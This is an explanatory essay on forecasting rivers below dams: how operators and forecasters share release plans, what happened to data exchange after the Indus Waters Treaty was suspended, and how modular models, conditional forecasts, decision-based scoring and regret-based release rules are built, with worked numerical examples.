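In 2005 the agencies were building a shared computer system for these exchanges. A simulation would calculate releases from the standard rules, and the operators could change them before the forecasters used them. If communications failed, the Weather Service could run its own copy of the simulation, but without the operators' judgement.

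The programme formally began in 2006, and CW3E, the Scripps research centre, calls it tremendously successful. But CW3E works closely with the agencies, and it praises the programme for better coordination, not for a measured fall in forecast errors. The schedules are also only plans that operators may revise when the next forecast comes out.

The arrangement required state funding and at least monthly meetings between senior managers. It also had to protect the power companies' plans for hydropower releases, which are commercially sensitive, so the system publishes only the finished river forecast. This gives electricity traders less information, but a trader with a good estimate of the runoff below a dam could subtract it from the forecast and roughly work out the release.

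Pumping data are harder to get, so a forecaster could start by asking irrigation organisations for their measurements of the water entering their canals.

### Do human forecasters know something the models don't?

The same forecast centre has done better than machine learning in a direct comparison. *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting* (Tran, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the centre's real forecasts with those of machine-learning models. The centre's staff run conventional river models and adjust the results when they think the models are wrong. According to Eos, a science news magazine, the comparison covered 50 places in California and Nevada from 2012 to 2022, with forecasts 1 to 96 hours ahead.

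The human forecasters predicted both flows and floods better than the machine-learning models, even though the models received the weather that actually occurred and the forecasters had to rely on biased weather forecasts. According to Eos, machine learning could be more accurate at very short lead times, but its accuracy declined quickly as lead time increased.

Tran and colleagues credit the forecasters' expertise, since people can recognise when a model has gone wrong or when its rainfall data are poor. But at least on the Yuba and the Feather, the forecasters may also have known the dams' planned releases. This would help most with forecasts a few days ahead, because for shorter ones the latest gauge reading already reflects the current release. The forecasters' advantage was larger at longer lead times, but expertise could also explain that. If knowing the release schedules explains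 much of the advantage, it should be larger below dams than on undammed rivers, and it should shrink when the models receive the schedules too.

McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting*, compared a neural network with official Weather Service forecasts and found almost the opposite pattern. The human forecaster was more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the network was significantly better after that. Both used the same imperfect rainfall forecast, according to an earlier version of the study. People therefore aren't always more accurate at longer lead times. The two studies used different networks and rivers, so comparing them can't show whether release schedules caused the California result.

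*Community HydroAgent* (2026) describes an attempt to turn forecasters' judgement into explicit steps. A system built on large language models compares a new flood with similar past floods and estimates ranges for its peak and volume. It uses those ranges to choose among prepared settings for a conventional river model, and people review the forecast before issuing a warning. In tests on the South Yamhill River in Oregon, the observed peaks and volumes fell within the estimated ranges, but this is good evidence only if the ranges were narrow. The system compares floods by rainfall, wetness and river conditions, and would also need information on planned releases before it could replace what a forecaster learns from a dam operator.

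### When an agreement breaks down

India and Pakistan shared river data for decades under the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. Each month, they had to exchange daily figures for river flow, reservoir releases and canal withdrawals, according to AquaPedia's *Indus Waters Treaty*. Monthly files come too late for a flood warning, but a forecaster needs them to train a model on past decisions. From July to October there were also near-continuous updates, with expected flood volumes and timings, Dawn's *Situationer* (2025) reports from Pakistan.

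The exchange began to decline around 2013. The commission that managed it last met in May 2022, according to the Pakistani commissioner's account in The News' *Weaponising river flows*. India suspended its participation in the treaty in April 2025 after an attack in Kashmir that it blamed on Pakistan. Pakistan denied involvement.

India still sent warnings during that summer's floods, through its diplomats in Islamabad, and described them as goodwill. Dawn reported that many contained little more than the category "high flood". In September, a spokesperson for Pakistan's foreign office complained that the information was less detailed than before (Arab News, *Pakistan says India not providing detailed river data*, 2025). A category is enough to put a town on alert, but forecasters need the size and timing of the flow to run a river model.

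After the suspension, India also restricted the flow through two dams for short periods, according to Chatham House's *India and Pakistan still cannot agree to restore the Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). Pakistan's forecasters therefore lost information about upstream decisions just as those decisions became less predictable. In June 2026, India's government said the suspension would continue. RANE's *What to expect if India starts halting Indus water flows to Pakistan* (2026) predicts that the reduced coordination will increase uncertainty much more than it changes the flow in the short term. None of these accounts measures how much less accurate Pakistan's forecasts became, and most of the detail comes from the Pakistani side.

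The Californian agencies all gain from a better forecast, but India's government can use the data as leverage. A forecaster who depends on a neighbour's data needs a model of the neighbour's dams to use if the neighbour withholds the data.

### Keeping the river and the rule separate

A forecaster can prepare for rule changes by building the forecast from three modules. One predicts the flow into the reservoir, one contains the operator's release rule, and one predicts how the released water moves downstream. When the operator adopts a new rule, the forecaster replaces only the release module, as the Bureau of Reclamation did for the Colorado River in August 2026.

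A forecast for the river below a dam can depend heavily on which release rule the forecaster assumes. In its 2025 assessment of the Yuba and Feather rivers, CW3E simulated a repeat of the 1997 flood under different rules, keeping the storm and rivers the same. At Oroville, one forecast-based rule began releasing water six days before the flood peaked, and another began ten days before. A forecaster who assumed the wrong one of these rules would miss the start of the release by four days, even with a perfect forecast of the inflow.

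The release module can be a trained model. *Integrating Explicit Dam Release Prediction into Fluvial Forecasting Systems* (2025) describes one for the Lindoso hydropower dam in Portugal. It uses electricity prices, the time and recent data to predict how much water will pass through the turbines, then feeds the prediction into a river forecasting system. The average error was about 4 cubic metres per second, compared with a turbine capacity of 240.

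This score doesn't show how much the price forecasts helped. They reach only one hour ahead, and the model also uses observed values from the previous 24 hours. Turbines that are running now will often still be running in an hour, so the model might score well without the prices. The data cover January 2023 to April 2025, when the dam spilled no water, so the model couldn't learn what the operator does in a flood.

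With separate modules, an error in the predicted inflow carries over into the predicted release and then into the river forecast. A single network can learn to correct for some errors of this kind. Single networks already do well on typical dammed rivers, so separate modules are most worth building where the release rule is likely to change.

Modules also make it easier to find the cause of an error. A forecaster who has measurements of inflow, storage and releases can test each module with the correct inputs.

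| What changed | Error in inflow | Error in release, given the true inflow and storage | Error downstream, given the true release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weather forecasts got worse | Grows | Same | Same |
| The operator adopted a new rule | Same | Grows | Same |
| Farms below the dam took more water | Same | Same | Grows |

Small changes in how a reservoir is operated take time to detect. Suppose the release module's daily errors normally scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 10 units, and a new rule lowers releases by 5. No single day's error would look unusual. But the average of 30 independent errors has a standard deviation of 10/√30, or about 1.8, so an average error of 5 would stand out after a month. In practice, detection would take longer because errors on successive days tend to be similar.

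### A forecast for each release

When the operator acts on the forecast, the forecaster can publish a conditional forecast, with one outcome for each possible release.

In this invented example, a one-day storm will arrive in two days. It will send 400 cubic metres per second into a reservoir, and an undammed tributary will bring another 280 to a town that floods at 500. The reservoir has room for about 8.6 million cubic metres, enough to hold back 100 cubic metres per second for one day. The operator can make more room by releasing water on both days before the storm. During the storm, the operator releases only what the reservoir can't hold. The example ignores inflow before the storm and the time the water takes to reach the town.

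| Release on each day before the storm | Room when the storm arrives | Release during the storm | Peak at the town | Peak if the storm is a tenth larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 580 | 648 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 | 480 | 548 |
| 100 | 300 | 100 | 380 | 448 |

A single forecast of 580 would be wrong as soon as the operator acted on it. The conditional forecast avoids this problem because each row already includes the operator's action, so the operator's choice only determines which row applies. The last column also shows that releasing 50 a day is enough only if the storm is no larger than expected.

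Residents of the town need only one of the three forecasts. Once the operator has chosen a release, the forecaster can publish the row for that release, much as the Californian forecasters publish river levels after they receive the release plans.

CW3E's assessment includes a release rule that works through conditional forecasts. The rule uses an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of likely inflows:

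1. For each forecast in the ensemble, simulate the reservoir for 14 days with no release.
2. At each time step, calculate the share of the simulations in which the water rises above the reservoir's limit.
3. Compare this share with the highest acceptable risk for that lead time.
4. If the risk is too high, find a release schedule that brings it down to the acceptable level.

For example, in a simulation of New Bullards Bar for 24 December 1996, a release of 18,600 cubic feet (about 530 cubic metres) per second was enough. The no-release forecast in step 1 is meant to show whether the operator needs to act, and nobody expects it to come true.

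Conditional forecasts become unwieldy when the outcome depends on many people's decisions. With three possible releases at each dam, two dams have 9 combinations and ten dams have 59,049. The forecast for each combination can also be wrong if other people respond to it, for example if farmers start pumping when they learn that a large release is likely.

### Releases that nobody has made

The numbers in the example come from adding up volumes of water, but a neural network trained on past records might not be able to produce them. Suppose the operator has always released nothing before small storms and 100 a day before large ones.

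| Storm | Release on each day before the storm | Peak at the town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0 | 300 |
| Large | 100 | 380 |

A network that uses releases but not the size of the storm could learn that early releases raise the peak by 80. Adding storm size to the inputs wouldn't solve the problem, because the record contains no large storm without an early release, and another 30 years under the same policy wouldn't add one. The correct peak for such a storm is 580, but a network that predicts 400 would fit the record just as well.

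Some releases are missing from the record because the dam can't make them. At New Bullards Bar, the existing spillway can't release much water before a storm unless the reservoir is already high, according to CW3E. A proposed second spillway, with construction due to begin in 2030, would allow earlier releases because its gates would be 31.5 feet lower. No network can learn the effects of those releases from the dam's history, but a physical model can calculate them from the volume of water and the size of the gates.

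The record may also lack the largest floods. CW3E found that the years with archived forecasts contained no floods large enough to test the new release rules properly, so its researchers scaled up two historical floods, the 1986 flood by up to 40% and the 1997 flood by up to 30%. A physical model makes such tests possible, but it can't predict how people downstream would respond to a release they had never seen.

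### Scoring a forecast by its use

If the operator prevents a flood, the forecaster can check the warning by estimating what the peak would have been without the operator's action. Suppose the operator in the example released 100 per day before the storm, and the town's gauge peaked at 380. Without the early release, the reservoir would have had room for only 100, so the operator would have had to release 300 during the storm instead of 100. The extra 200 would have raised the peak to 580, so the warning was correct.

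The forecaster should define "without action" before the storm. If the phrase meant no dam at all, the peak would have been 680, and the same forecast would have been 100 too low.

Another approach is to score a forecast by the decisions it leads to. In the next example, two forecasters predict what the peak would be without early releases. The operator then chooses, from the same three options, the smallest release that brings the forecast peak below 500.

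| True peak without early releases | Forecaster A | Result | Forecaster B | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 300 | No flood | 340 | No flood |
| 520 | 490 | Town floods | 560 | Flood prevented |
| 580 | 580 | Flood prevented | 620 | Flood prevented |

Forecaster A's mean squared error is 300 and forecaster B's is 1,600, but the town flooded only with forecaster A. Forecaster B's larger errors did no harm because they were all too high and each storm refilled the reservoir. In a dry winter, forecasting too high could waste water. Forecaster A could also have prevented the flood by adding that the forecast of 490 might be off by 30 or more. *Reimagining how flood warnings can inform decision‐making and community actions* (Tran, Huan and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats communicating uncertainty as essential to warnings people can act on.

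A decision-based score depends on who is deciding. A farmer who needs the stored water in August might prefer forecaster A, so forecasters should also publish ordinary accuracy scores.

The most direct way to measure the benefit of forecasts would be to withhold some of them at random, as hospitals can do with a model's predictions. Suppose that dangerous storms flood a town 80% of the time without a forecast and 20% of the time with one. Ten storms with a forecast and ten without would usually be enough to show the difference. But the town would flood about eight times in the ten storms without a forecast, instead of about twice. It is very hard to justify putting residents through six extra floods for an experiment they may not have agreed to, if the forecaster already expects the warnings to work.

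Some experiments are easier to defend. If an agency can't introduce a new forecast at every dam at once, it can draw lots to decide which dams get it first. It can also randomly assign two versions of a forecast when nobody knows which is better. Withholding seasonal water supply forecasts would put fewer lives at risk than withholding flood warnings, but farmers could still lose crops.

### Release rules for imperfect forecasts

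A reservoir operator who uses forecasts needs a release rule that still works when the forecasts are wrong. CW3E's *Comparing the Robustness of Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operating Policies under Forecast Uncertainty* (2026) describes how Will Taylor, Zach Brodeur and two colleagues compared three rules in simulations of Lake Oroville. They scored each rule by how much empty space the reservoir would need to get through a flood safely. A rule that needs less space lets the operator store more water.

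- Model predictive control recalculates the best releases every day from the latest forecast.
- Ensemble forecast operations is the method that compares the risk of overfilling with an acceptable level.
- The cumulative method is simpler and uses only the total inflow forecast for the next one to five days.

Real forecasts exist for only a few large floods, so the researchers generated 100 artificial sets of forecasts with errors similar to those of real ones. They tested the rules on four historical floods and enlarged versions of them. Model predictive control did very well with the original forecasts, but its results varied much more than the other rules' results across the artificial ones, probably because it follows each new forecast closely, including its errors. The cumulative method was less sensitive to errors but generally needed more space. Ensemble forecast operations seemed to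 work better on unfamiliar forecasts when the researchers had tuned it on artificial ones.

For floods smaller than a 300-year event, Oroville needed much less empty space under nearly all the rules than it keeps now. With perfect 14-day forecasts, it would have needed almost none. In many cases, however, the weight given to flood risk mattered more than the type of rule. Changing the rule may therefore matter less than deciding how much flood risk to accept, which is partly a political choice. These results come from simulations of one reservoir, where enough water flowed in later in the season to refill it after early releases. Reservoirs with less reliable late-season inflow could lose more water.

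Artificial forecasts are useful only if future errors resemble past ones. In *A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Wilson, Hughes and colleagues (2025) consider what operators can do when nobody knows the probabilities or people can't agree on them. They suggest simulating several strategies in many possible futures, finding the conditions in which each fails, and revising the strategies. One measure of failure is regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future.

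The table applies this to the three releases in the earlier example. It assumes a penalty of 10 points for a flood and 1 point for losing 100 units of water. Water is lost only if the storm misses, because otherwise the reservoir refills.

| Release on each day before the storm | Regret if the storm misses | Regret if it comes as forecast | Regret if it is a tenth larger | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
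| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An operator who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible would release 100 a day, and wouldn't need to estimate how likely each future is. But this choice depends on how much harm each outcome does. If a flood did no more harm than losing 100 units of water, releasing 100 a day would have the largest regret of the three options.

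Wilson and colleagues also propose that operators switch between sets of rules as a storm develops, for example when the reservoir passes a certain level or the type of storm changes. They found no examples of operators using such a method for reservoir decisions, and they describe short-term uses of this kind of planning as new territory. Simulating thousands of futures may take too long during a flood, so operators might have to run the simulations in advance.

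Rule switching could make the river harder to forecast with a network that learns from past flows, because each set of rules might apply for only a few hours or days at a time. If the operators published their switching points, a forecaster with a separate release module could add them directly to that module.
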